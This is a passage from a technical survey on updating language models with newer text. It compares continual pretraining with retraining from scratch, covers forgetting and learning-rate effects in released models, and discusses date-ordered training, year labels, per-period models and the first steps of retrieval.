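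Taken literally, the formula implies that a model with less original training would eventually overtake one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this in very long runs of a small model, but random variation between runs was too large to show whether it happens. They did not see it in a larger model.

However, training from scratch can overtake updating an existing model if there is enough new text. *ATLAS* (2025) compared training a single-language model from a multilingual checkpoint with training one from random weights, using equal compute. The model started from the checkpoint performed better at first, but the one trained from scratch passed it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

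A monthly web update in TiC-LM is only 1 or 2 billion tokens, far below that range, and one month's web text is much more like the previous month's than one language is like another. Continuing is clearly the better choice for any one update. Over the whole decade, though, the updates in the larger run added up to 220 billion tokens. The results of Liew and Kato and of *ATLAS* give reason to expect that occasionally retraining from scratch is worthwhile, but neither study used text ordered by date, so the results don't show after how many years.

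### What only retraining allows

A new model can have a new tokenizer. In an existing model, each token in the vocabulary has its own learned weights, and the rest of the network depends on text being split the same way as in training. A developer can add a few tokens for new words and train weights for them, but replacing the whole vocabulary discards much of what the model has learned. An old tokenizer may split a new name or technical term into several tokens where a newer tokenizer would use one, so the text takes more time and computation to process. All the models in TiC-LM used the same tokenizer, so the retrained series did not benefit from newer ones.

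Retraining also allows a new architecture, meaning a different number of layers, different layer widths or a different way of passing information between layers. Updating restricts these choices, but a trained model can still be made larger. Liew and Kato enlarged trained models either by stacking copies of the existing layers on top of the originals or by adding units to each layer in a way that initially leaves the model's output unchanged.

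A model with half a billion weights, enlarged to a billion by stacking, did better than a billion-weight model trained from scratch when the second stage of training was short. With more tokens, the enlarged model's improvement levelled off and the model trained from scratch overtook it. Enlarging an old model can therefore save computing when the further training is short, but starting again may be better for a long training run. More fundamental changes of design may leave little of the old network to reuse.

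Continual pretraining makes old data harder to remove. A developer may lose the right to use a collection, or may have to delete personal information from it. An update can leave that text out, but the weights still carry the influence of earlier training on it. Retraining from scratch without the text avoids that influence, provided the developer also finds the copies. Finding them is not easy in web text, as Cheng and colleagues showed when they traced old Wikipedia pages to other websites.

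Deleting old data leaves less text to replay during continual pretraining, so developers who need to delete more of it have less protection against forgetting. Full retraining also requires the archive, and more of it at once, but it does not have to preserve what the model learned from deleted text.

Retraining also lets a developer correct mistakes in preparing the data. If a developer finds after five years that a filter let in a lot of spam, continual pretraining can apply a better filter only to new months and the text it replays, while retraining can apply it to all the data. Retraining can also give older years a smaller share of the data throughout training, as Thomas and colleagues suggested, whereas the updated models in TiC-LM had already used half their training tokens on text from 2013.

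### Larger models, accuracy and post-training

Commercial models can have hundreds of times as many weights as TiC-LM's, and developers train even small commercial models for much longer. The larger updated run processed about 147 tokens per weight, while the smaller K2-Horizon models used some 22 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. If long training makes a model learn less readily, as Liew and Kato found, the comparison between updating and retraining could come out differently for commercial models. TiC-LM's two model sizes differ only by a factor of three, which is not enough to predict how large the difference would be.

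The dated tests also measure only how well a model predicts text, not how many questions about recent events it answers correctly.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) offers some evidence at a larger scale and with tests of accuracy. The researchers removed most documents about the programming language Rust from a collection of text, leaving 3% of the usual share, and trained a model with 7 billion weights on the rest. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy. A model that was trained on the full collection and was otherwise about as good at predicting text reached 76%.

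The model was then trained further on the full collection. It made up half of the difference in accuracy with 2.1% of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach the same level from random weights. A model that has missed a subject can evidently learn a good part of it quickly.

The first model's ability to write working code took longer to recover. When it began to receive the missing documents, 18% of its attempts at 212 small programming tasks compiled, compared with 45% of the other model's. After further training equal to 13% of its training tokens, the first model reached 37%, compared with 41% for the other.

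An experiment on capital cities in the same paper shows how much the starting checkpoint matters. The researchers kept 7-billion-weight models from learning to predict the names of capitals, then let them learn the names from six different points in training. From the last checkpoint, two models reached the required level with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens needed from the start. From the third-to-last, they needed 15% and 22%, and from the three earliest, they never reached it.

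These results seem to contradict Liew and Kato's, but the two experiments measured different things. Liew and Kato measured how much a long update keeps lowering the loss on a large body of code or mathematics. The capital-city test measured how soon a model picks up one specific kind of fact. A well-trained model could pick up such facts quickly and still gain little from ever longer training. Yearly or monthly updates involve both kinds of learning, since each contains many separate new facts as well as gradual changes in language. In the 7-billion-weight experiments, however, the researchers had withheld the material, so the models had not learned an older answer that the new text contradicted.

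TiC-LM trains only base models, without instruction tuning. A developer who released every monthly version as an assistant would have to repeat the post-training 113 times or find a way to carry it over. The smaller K2-Horizon models used about 1.1% as many tokens for supervised fine-tuning as for pretraining. At that ratio, fine-tuning a model trained on 440 billion tokens would take about 5 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the monthly update.

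## What released models learn and forget when trained on newer text

Li and colleagues trained their own models from random weights. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Firat Öncel and colleagues instead updated six released models and measured what each gained and lost.

All six are open base models: OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, and Gemma-3-1B from Google. The last number in each name is the approximate number of weights in billions. The knowledge cutoff is August 2024 for Gemma and December 2023 for the others. The researchers continued each model's pretraining on FineWeb-Edu text from crawls made after its cutoff, up to June 2025. Most runs used the 6 billion tokens that scored highest on a quality filter, and a few used a broader set of 40 billion. The researchers did not deliberately add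 older text as replay in any run.

The test questions came from Daily Oracle, the collection of questions about each day's news, which was extended to June 2025 and split into questions from before and after each model's cutoff. The main score is Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer and ranges from 0 to 1. It penalises models that favour one answer. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" is right half the time but scores only 0.33.

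### Gains on the news questions

After the update, Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and 0.027 on questions from before it. The models differed widely:

| Model | Change after cutoff | Change before cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.02 | 0.00 |
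| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Both averages are statistically significant, but the smallest changes may be due to chance, because scores moved by up to 0.015 when the researchers repeated two of the runs. They also tried two to nine learning rates for each model and reported the best, which tends to make gains look larger. Three Qwen3 models from Alibaba still gained 0.028 to 0.054 on the later questions without this search. But Qwen's developers publish no cutoff, so the researchers assumed December 2023.

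The update had little effect on general ability. Every model's average across thirteen standard tests, including science questions and arithmetic, stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. Scores on individual tests changed more. OLMo2-7B, which gained the most on the news questions, fell from 0.64 to 0.58 on commonsense questions and from 0.92 to 0.88 on arithmetic, but rose from 0.79 to 0.84 on yes-or-no questions about a supplied passage.

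### How much of the gain is new knowledge

Much of the improvement on later questions may not come from learning about the events themselves. The best evidence is an experiment in which Öncel and colleagues updated Llama-3.2-3B in three rounds, each on half a year of text, and tested it after every round:

| Questions from | Original model | After text from early 2024 | After text from late 2024 | After text from early 2025 | Single update on all the text |
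|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| Early 2024 | 0.482 | 0.506 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Late 2024 | 0.505 | 0.535 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.554 |
| Early 2025 | 0.507 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.589 | 0.591 |

The first round used only text from early 2024, yet it raised the score on questions from early 2025 by 0.059. That is more than twice its effect on questions from early 2024, and over two-thirds of the final gain on the 2025 questions. Training on text from early 2025 then added only 0.013. Newer text may supply background, such as who is standing in an election, that makes later events easier to guess. It may also make the model better at this kind of question.

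The researchers take two further results as evidence that the models did not just memorise pages. On questions about pages published after the last of the training text, the six models gained an average of 0.028, almost exactly as much as on questions from before the cutoff. On questions the researchers wrote about articles in the training text, the models gained no more than on Daily Oracle, where only about 1% of questions come from such articles. These results also suggest that the models learned few specific facts from the training text.

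For Gemma, part of the gain reflects a better balance between "yes" and "no". At its best learning rate, its Macro-F1 on Daily Oracle's later yes-or-no questions (called true/false in the paper) rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%.

The study has no control model updated on the same amount of similar text from before the cutoff, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the text being newer. It also doesn't compare the updated models with a model retrained from scratch, so it shows what one update does to a released model but not whether retraining would do better.

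### Answers gained and lost

An average can stay level while a model gains some answers and loses others. Öncel and colleagues therefore checked each question before and after the update. Acquisition is the share of all questions that the model first answered wrongly and then correctly, and forgetting is the share that went the other way. The table gives both as percentages:

| Model | True/false before cutoff: gained / lost | True/false after cutoff: gained / lost | Multiple-choice after cutoff: gained / lost |
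|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 / 9.3 | 25.3 / 13.1 | 11.8 / 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 / 13.1 | 20.6 / 15.6 | 6.2 / 1.5 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 / 12.3 | 21.5 / 16.7 | 11.3 / 8.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 / 10.4 | 18.1 / 13.2 | 8.8 / 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 / 8.5 | 16.0 / 14.2 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 11.8 | 2.3 / 1.1 |

On later true/false questions, OLMo2-7B gained correct answers on 25.3% and lost them on 13.1%, a net gain of 12.2 percentage points. That should equal the change in accuracy, but the paper reports accuracy rising only 9 points, from 54% to 63%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, though both results show a clear gain.

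Models that gained more answers also lost more. Across 191 pairs of results from different models, learning rates and training sets, the best-fitting line was:

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

The line predicts that an update that corrects 20% of answers will lose 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.025 = 0.145, or 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5 points. If an update corrects less than about 6% of answers, the line predicts a net loss. In practice, 82% of the results were net gains. Öncel and colleagues attribute the link between gains and losses to networks storing facts in overlapping sets of weights, so that a change that adds one fact disturbs others.

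Guessing would produce a similar pattern. A model that doesn't know an answer may guess correctly before an update and wrongly after it, without having forgotten anything. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that two random guessers on true/false questions would show 25% forgetting. They estimate the share of losses to expect from guessing as:

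chance forgetting = (1 − a₁)/(k − 1) · (1 − a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after training, and k is the number of options. For OLMo2-7B on later true/false questions, the formula gives 0.46 × 0.37, or about 17%. That is more than the 13.1% it lost, so guessing could account for all of its losses. By the same calculation, about 8 points of its 25.3% acquisition are beyond chance.

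The correction assumes that a model's guesses before and after training are independent. A lightly updated model probably repeats many of its old guesses. If so, fewer answers change by chance than the correction allows for, and some of the losses it removes are real. The corrected figures may therefore understate forgetting, though the raw figures overstate it.

### Why earlier tests found more forgetting

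Öncel and colleagues attribute how little the models forgot overall to the many repeated pages in their crawls, which acted as unplanned replay. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls, because they found that doing both left worse text, with more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists.

Earlier experiments used separate streams of new text and found much more forgetting. In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (2021), Jang, Ye and colleagues updated T5, a Google model with 737 million weights, by training it on four passes through about 168 million tokens of recent news. They tested it by having it fill in a name or other detail removed from a sentence. On facts that do not change, such as where someone was born, the score fell from 24.17% to 12.89%. On facts that had changed, it rose from 1.62% to 10.17%. By the researchers'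 measure, the model lost 1.08 unchanging facts for each new or updated one it gained.

Training repeatedly on the same articles made the forgetting worse. When the researchers trained on a tenth of the news eight times over, the score on unchanging facts fell to 11.86%, although training took only a fifth as many steps. When they split that tenth by date into two successive updates, again with eight passes over each, the score fell to 9.40%.

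Replay, which mixes in some of the original training text, did little to help T5. It raised the score on unchanging facts only from 12.89% to 13.92%, and reduced the score on changed facts from 10.17% to 6.49%. The original web collection was about 750 times the size of the news collection, so a small sample could cover few of the facts at risk of being forgotten. LoRA worked better, scoring 16.58% on unchanging facts and 12.77% on changed ones.

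In *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the same group compared updates on whole copies of Wikipedia with updates on only the text that had changed. They updated GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, every month from September to December 2021. A full copy has about 4.6 billion tokens, and the changes in a month about 350 million. After the fourth update, the perplexities on short statements of fact were as follows:

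| Training text each month | Unchanged facts | New or changed facts |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 357 | 452 |
| Full copy of Wikipedia | 381 | 435 |
| Changed text only | 392 | 365 |
| Changed text with replay | 314 | 323 |

The numbers are high because the statements are bare strings of a subject, a relation and an object, not natural sentences. Training on changed text alone took about 2.5 hours a month, compared with 24 for full copies, and the model learned the changed facts far better. But it got worse at unchanged facts in every month. With replay, training took about 6 hours, and the model ended up better at both kinds of fact.

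A full copy of Wikipedia is an extreme case of a crawl that repeats old pages. Training on it limits forgetting, but the model barely learns the new facts because they make up so little of the text. The repeated pages in FineWeb-Edu may likewise have helped the six models retain their existing knowledge while limiting how many new facts they learned.

The repeated pages are a plausible reason for the different results, but the studies also differ in model size, learning rate, number of passes over the training text and type of test. Öncel and colleagues did not run an update without the repeated pages, so they could not measure how much those pages protected against forgetting.

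### Learning rate, amount of text and LoRA

The best learning rate for recalling news differed between models. Öncel and colleagues tested nine rates on Gemma-3-1B and recommend about 0.00003. At that rate, the model's average score across all the questions rose from 0.46 to 0.51. At a rate ten times higher, the score fell to 0.45, although the model's average on the general tests continued to rise. General test scores are therefore a poor guide when the aim is to teach a model recent facts.

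The paper's results for other models do not support a learning rate of 0.00003 as a general rule. For OLMo2-1B, a rate of 0.000001 raised the average news score from 0.45 to 0.50, while 0.000026 lowered it to 0.44. Llama-3.2-1B did worse at every rate tested, and its performance fell further as the rate increased. A developer would have to find the right rate for each model, preferably with dated questions that are not used in the final test.

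Using more text made little difference. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B, 40 billion tokens gave almost the same results as the 6 billion with the highest quality scores. OLMo2-1B gained about 0.02 more from the larger set. Seven passes over the smaller set hardly changed Gemma's score. The researchers tracked two models during training, and the performance of both levelled off within the first third of it.

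Öncel and colleagues conclude that the quality of the text matters more than the quantity, which is a practical argument for short updates. An early adjustment to newer text or to the style of the questions could also explain the results, since its effect would level off in the way they observed. If the models were mainly gaining facts about events, the larger set should have helped more, because seven times as much text should mention many more events. Both sets also contain only pages that the filter rated as fairly educational, so the comparison provides little evidence about unfiltered web text.

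LoRA performed nearly as well as training all the weights when its added matrices were large enough. On later questions, training all the weights raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 0.484 to 0.540, while LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. LoRA used less memory than training all the weights but took about as long, because each training step still passes through the whole frozen model. The developer can also undo a LoRA update by removing the added matrices, unless they have been merged into the original weights.

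### Whether long pretraining makes models harder to update

The three Llama models had trained on the most text and, on average, gained the least. Öncel and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to absorb new knowledge as its number of training tokens per weight rises. OLMo2-7B had about 555 tokens per weight and gained the most, while Llama-3.2-1B had about 7,260 and lost slightly.

Llama-3.1-8B does not fit this pattern, because it had the second-lowest ratio, about 1,870, but the second-smallest gain. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the ratio and the overall gain was −0.63, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. With so few models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 16% of the time. The models also differ in design and training data, and Llama-3.1-8B started with the highest score, which left it less room to improve.

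Other work gives better evidence that long training can make a model harder to change later, though it describes more than one problem. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier model than OLMo2-1B. The base model kept improving with more training. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion.

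To find out why, they trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on different amounts of text, then added random noise to those weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Long training had made the models easier to damage, and past a certain point the extra damage outweighed the benefit of starting from a better model. A lower learning rate reduces the damage but also limits what the model can learn.

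This may explain why Llama-3.2-1B did so badly at higher learning rates. At a rate of 0.00001, its Macro-F1 on later true/false questions fell from 0.56 to 0.44, while Gemma's rose from 0.49 to 0.56. However, Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in OLMo-7B, which had trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per weight. Larger models may tolerate more training, or the effect may appear only after more tokens.

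A model can also become slower to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measured this separately from forgetting in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those for the vocabulary, on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

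Early cycles made Vietnamese easier for the larger models to learn, but every model eventually began to learn it less efficiently. This decline began after the first cycle in the smallest model and after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens, in the model with 83 million weights. It began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. A decline also occurred when the training text was a steady mixture of languages, so abrupt changes of language cannot be the only cause.

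These models are far smaller than any that developers release, and a new language is a much greater change than another year of web text. The result supports Liew and Kato's concern about updating one model indefinitely, but does not show when it would matter for a commercial model. In the test of Llama-3.2-3B, the model scored almost the same after three rounds of updates as one updated in a single run, but eighteen months of text is too little to rule out a gradual decline.

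### What remains after post-training

An updated base model still has to be fine-tuned to become an assistant. Öncel and colleagues gave the original and updated versions of OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same supervised fine-tuning, followed in some runs by DPO. Apart from random variation, any difference between the resulting assistants therefore came from the earlier update.

The updated OLMo2-7B kept its gain through fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 57% of later true/false questions correctly, compared with 52% for the original, and 46% of later multiple-choice questions, compared with 44%. Adding DPO raised the updated version's true/false accuracy to 59% and left the original's at 52%.

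The results for Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. With the better of two learning rates, the updated assistant answered 47% of later multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 38% for the original. On true/false questions, accuracy rose from 53% to 55%, but Macro-F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47 because the model favored one of the two answers more heavily than before. Adding DPO lowered some of the updated model's scores, but the drops were small enough to be random variation.

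These tests always applied the update before post-training, so they do not show how the same update would affect a finished assistant, including its refusals. Harmon and colleagues found that base models followed instructions less well after their developers had trained them further on code. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might answer and then go on to write code, which made the answer hard to extract. Giving the model a few worked examples reduced the problem, so some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to present information it still retained.

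## Whether training in date order makes later updates easier

Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the models that Öncel and colleagues updated had probably learned from text of all years in random order. Repeated updating presents the years in date order. If the order itself changes what a model knows, or how quickly it learns new facts, a developer who expects to update a model might do better to train it in date order from the start.

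### Ordered and shuffled web text

*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 6 billion weights, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. One was trained on the crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, with about 315 billion tokens per year. The other was trained on a shuffled mixture of crawls from 2020 to 2024.

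The ordered run amounts to a series of yearly updates without deliberate replay. Its learning rate stayed constant from year to year, as in the infinite schedules that Ibrahim and colleagues tested. To finish a model for each year, the researchers trained a copy on about 126 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate. This gave them eight models with successive cutoffs.

The models were tested on KairosQA, a set of 7,167 multiple-choice questions built for this purpose from Wikidata, an open database of facts. The correct answer to each question changes at least twice between 2018 and 2025. For example, one question asks who was head coach of the Charlotte Hornets in a given year. The answer is James Borrego for 2019 and Charles Lee for 2024. The wrong options are mostly people who held the same post in other years, so a model has to link each name to the right date. Each question has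 four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020, and its accuracy fell almost to chance for 2024. The final ordered model scored 32.4% for 2020 and 38.6% for 2024. If the shuffled model's five years had equal shares, it trained on about 500 billion tokens from 2024 crawls, more than the ordered model did, so a shortage of recent text does not explain its result. Fabre and colleagues suggest that it does better on older facts because successive crawls repeat them. In ordered training, the newest pages come last and can override earlier answers.

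The two models' different training periods complicate the comparison. The final ordered model also trained on pages from 2025, many of which would mention events and office-holders of 2024. The ordered model's earlier versions give better evidence. Each scored highest on the year just before its cutoff, whereas shuffled versions with different amounts of training all had nearly the same pattern of scores. On the questions from *Set the Clock*, however, all the models scored so low that the researchers could not draw firm conclusions.

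Training in date order made little difference to general ability by the end. The shuffled model scored higher on a group of standard tests for the first half of training, but the ordered model caught up in the final third. Part of the ordered model's early lag came from the older crawls. When the researchers finished the 2021 version on text from 2024 instead of 2021, its score on these tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%.

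The ordered model knew less about older years than about recent ones, and two attempts to correct this failed. In one, the final stage of training used half 2025 text and half 2020 text. This slightly improved multiple-choice answers about the past but worsened those about 2021 to 2025. In the other, the researchers averaged the weights of the yearly versions:

| Model | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
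|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final ordered model | 34.1% | 32.4% | 35.2% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Average weighted towards recent versions | 32.3% | 31.7% | 33.8% | 33.5% | 29.6% |
| Equal average of all versions | 29.7% | 26.9% | 25.2% | 24.6% | 23.7% |

Both averages did worse than the final model on every year, including the oldest.

These results concern what a model knows after training in date order, but Fabre and colleagues did not update the ordered and shuffled models with the same new text to see which learned it faster.

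### Updating one fact at a time

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, directly measured how fast models update, using facts about invented people. Each person has a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A person's birthday never changes, while their employer changes about ten times between 2000 and 2024. Each person appears in 1,000 short records that each state all six facts.

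The researchers trained models with 110 million, 350 million and 682 million weights on these records. The ordered training sets presented each person's records in date order, and the shuffled sets presented the same records in random order. Some training sets began every record with its year, some did so for half the records, and some left the year out.

They then trained a LoRA adapter on a single sentence, such as one giving a person's new employer, and counted the steps until the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The table shows the median number of steps needed to overwrite a fact:

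| Weights | Year in training records | Ordered | Shuffled | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | No | 51 | 88 | 42% |
| 110 million | Yes | 53 | 73 | 27% |
| 350 million | No | 50 | 116 | 57% |
| 350 million | Yes | 55 | 90 | 39% |
| 682 million | No | 49 | 118 | 58% |
| 682 million | Yes | 54 | 87.5 | 38% |

Ordered models also needed 29% to 54% fewer steps to learn a fact about a new person. They still needed fewer steps when the researchers trained all the weights, changed the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), or required the new answer to reach a probability of at least one half.

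Including the year gave the shuffled models part of the same benefit, reducing their steps by 17% to 26%, while the ordered models became slightly slower. The comparison is not exact, because the update sentences for these models also began with a year.

### The step law

Zhao and Zhu estimate the number of steps with a formula:

steps ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g‖)

D is the gap the update has to close, which is the natural logarithm of the old answer's probability minus the natural logarithm of the new answer's probability. If the old answer starts out 1,000 times as likely, D is about 6.9. As in the formula for a training step, η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, here of the loss on the new answer. ‖g‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, one for each trainable weight. A is a constant fitted to the experiments.

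The formula follows from the first step taken by the optimizer, Adam. That step moves every weight by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of the weight's gradient, so the new answer's log-probability rises by about η · ‖g‖. Because the new answer is still very unlikely, this rise takes hardly any probability from the old answer, and the gap closes by nearly the same amount. Later steps make somewhat more progress than the first, and A, which has a fitted value of 1.27, corrects for this. Dividing the gap by the average progress per step gives the number of steps.

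Suppose, with invented numbers, that D is 10, η is 0.00001 and ‖g‖ is 15,750. Each step then closes the gap by about 0.2, and the update takes 50 steps. If the gradient were half as large, the update would take 100 steps.

By the formula, most of the saving comes from larger gradients. In the smallest models trained without years, the ordered model started with a gap 1.27 times the shuffled model's, but its gradient was 2.82 times as large, so it learned the new answer sooner.

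Across 18 combinations of model size and training set, predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91, but the formula can be far off for individual pairs. With 110 million weights and dated records, the ordered model's gap was 1.03 times the shuffled model's, and its gradient was 2.02 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that the ordered model needs about 49% fewer steps, but it actually needed 27% fewer. One reason is that a shuffled model's gradient grows more during an update, so a single value of A underestimates how fast it updates. When A is fitted separately, it is 1.19 to 1.41 for ordered models and 1.42 to 1.67 for shuffled ones.

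The law also requires measuring the gradient on the finished model, so it shows where the saving comes from but not why date order produces larger gradients.

### What ordered models forget

In these experiments, models trained in date order answered questions about earlier years poorly. A model could answer questions about 2005 well while it was training on records from around that time, but lost that ability as it moved on to later records. This happened in each of five passes through the records. Models trained on shuffled records did well on all the years tested.

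Zhao and Zhu attribute this to how much the year helps prediction during training. In the ordered data, a person's next record repeats the same values about 99% of the time, so a model can predict them by remembering only the current values, without using the date. In the shuffled data, the values repeat only about 20% of the time because neighbouring records may be many years apart, so a model has to learn which values belong to which year.

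Their mixed ordering is meant to keep both advantages. Records from before 2021 are dated and shuffled, and records from 2021 onwards follow in each person's date order, with half of the dates removed. A model with 110 million weights trained this way accurately answered questions about both past and current facts. Compared with a model trained on the same records fully shuffled, it needed 16% to 44% fewer update steps, and the updates damaged 5% to 57% fewer facts about other people. Four published knowledge-editing methods also worked better on it, with 50% to 63% less damage to facts about other people.

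The same approach worked on invented software tools whose settings change between versions. When the question gave no version number, the mixed-order model gave the latest setting 98% of the time, compared with 26% for the shuffled model. But this test puts the shuffled model at an unusual disadvantage, because real web pages often contain other clues to their age. Here, if a record has no version number and appears in random order, the model can't tell whether its setting is the latest.

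### Adding dates to training text

A developer can also label training text by year to keep facts from different years separate. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* added a prefix such as "year: 2014" to each training sentence. With these labels, a model can learn that Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019, rather than spreading its probability over both clubs.

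The researchers started from T5 models with 737 million weights and trained them further on news from 2010 to 2018, with names and dates removed for the model to fill in. They compared a single model trained without year labels, a single model trained with them, and nine separate models, one per year. The tests covered facts that change over time and the prediction of missing words in news:

| Training | Facts, 2010–18 (F1) | Facts, 2019–20 (F1) | News perplexity, 2010–18 | News perplexity, 2019–20 |
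|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no labels | 28.1 | 19.8 | 11.68 | 14.37 |
| One model, year labels | 29.6 | 22.2 | 11.33 | 13.58 |
| Nine yearly models | 28.5 | 21.8 | 13.62 | 23.30 |

The labels gave small but consistent gains. When asked for the head of the UK government in 2011, the model without labels gave Theresa May, who took office later, while the model with labels correctly gave David Cameron. The labels did not help the smallest model (110 million weights) on facts, and they helped the largest (11 billion) most.

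The labels made more difference when the researchers added news from 2019. When half the update's examples came from 2019 and half from earlier years, the labelled model needed 10,000 steps to match a model trained on all the years together for 300,000. It lost little of its older knowledge when new text made up no more than about 60% of the mixture. The unlabelled model also learned the 2019 news, but got worse on the earlier years at every mixture tested.

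The 30-fold saving is relative to a model that also started from T5, not to full pretraining. The date labels are approximate, since an article published in 2018 may describe events from 1990, and crawl dates would be even less accurate.

### A separate model for each period

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, went further and trained six models from scratch, each on two years of web text between 2013 and 2024. Each has 480 million weights. To answer a question about a given year, the system leaves out any model trained on a later period and combines the predictions of the rest:

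P(next token) = Σ wₖ · Pₖ(next token)

Pₖ is the probability from model k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small extra network can set them based on the input. Adding a new period means training one more model and leaving the existing ones unchanged, so the update cannot overwrite their knowledge.

On about 10,000 multiple-choice questions whose answers depend on the year, the best versions were about 3 percentage points more accurate than other companies' models with around 3 billion weights. A question about 2024 uses all six of the system's models, which together have about 2.9 billion weights, so the system is then about as large as those competitors, although Faro and colleagues stress how much smaller their models are. The safeguard of leaving out later models helps only with questions about the past, because a question about 2024 has no later model to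 leave out.

Splitting the text reduced general ability. The best combined system averaged 49.6% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5% for a single 480-million-weight model trained on all 100 billion tokens. Each of the six models had trained on only 9 to 25 billion tokens. The nine yearly T5 models had a similar weakness, with much higher perplexity on later news than either single model.

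### From small models to large ones

Zhao and Zhu's own test on Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google assistant with 9 billion weights, is the best evidence that their result extends to larger models. They trained it further on 140 million tokens of ordinary web text plus questions and answers about 5,324 facts from KairosQA. They presented recent answers in date order and mixed in dated questions about earlier years at random. Accuracy on questions about current facts that didn't specify a year rose from 42% to 98%. The original Gemma then needed 1.3 times as many steps to overwrite a fact as the ordered version, and a version trained on the same material in shuffled order needed 1.8 times as many.

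This supports the small-model result with real facts, but the training text stated the answers in the same form as the test. Training on that text also preserved only the facts it contained. On other KairosQA facts, both versions got wrong about a quarter of the questions about past years that the original Gemma had answered correctly.

Ordinary web text probably produces a weaker effect, because each new crawl still includes old pages with old answers. That may be why Fabre and colleagues' ordered model was only 4.5 points less accurate on 2018 than on 2024, while Zhao and Zhu's ordered models lost most of what they had learned about earlier years.

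The length of a yearly update depends mainly on how much new text the developer wants the model to process, so learning one sentence in half the steps would not necessarily halve the update's cost. Faster learning might allow a lower learning rate or fewer repetitions of each fact, but none of these studies measured that.

A direct test would update two models of several billion weights on the same new crawl, one pretrained in date order and the other on shuffled data. Both would need the same amount of earlier training, because long pretraining can itself slow later learning. Until someone runs this test, the case for ordering a large model's entire pretraining by date rests more on how current its answers are than on how easily it can be updated.

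## Retrieval compared with changing the weights

Training in date order, like the other methods so far, puts new facts into a model's weights. Retrieval supplies them in documents instead. Getting the right answer then takes several steps, and outdated information can get back in at each of them.

### From question to answer

A retrieval system usually works in five steps:

1. Index: A program splits the documents into passages and stores them in searchable form. A keyword index lists the words in each passage, while an embedding index stores a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
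2. Query: The system turns the user's question into a search. Simple systems search for the question itself. In agentic search, the model writes a query, reads the results and writes further queries until it has enough to answer.
3. Ranking: The search program scores the passages against the query and keeps the best few.
4. Insertion: The system places these passages in the model's input, with the question and instructions for using them.
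5. Answer: The model predicts an answer from the whole input.

An index is only as recent as its last update. If a crawler last visited a ministry's website before a reshuffle, the system will retrieve the former minister's name. Updating the index helps, but pages about the former minister usually stay online alongside the new ones.

An out-of-date model can write out-of-date search queries. A model whose training text ends in 2024 might add "2024" to a search for the latest winner of a prize, which would bring up the wrong pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong dates in queries among the common causes of failure.

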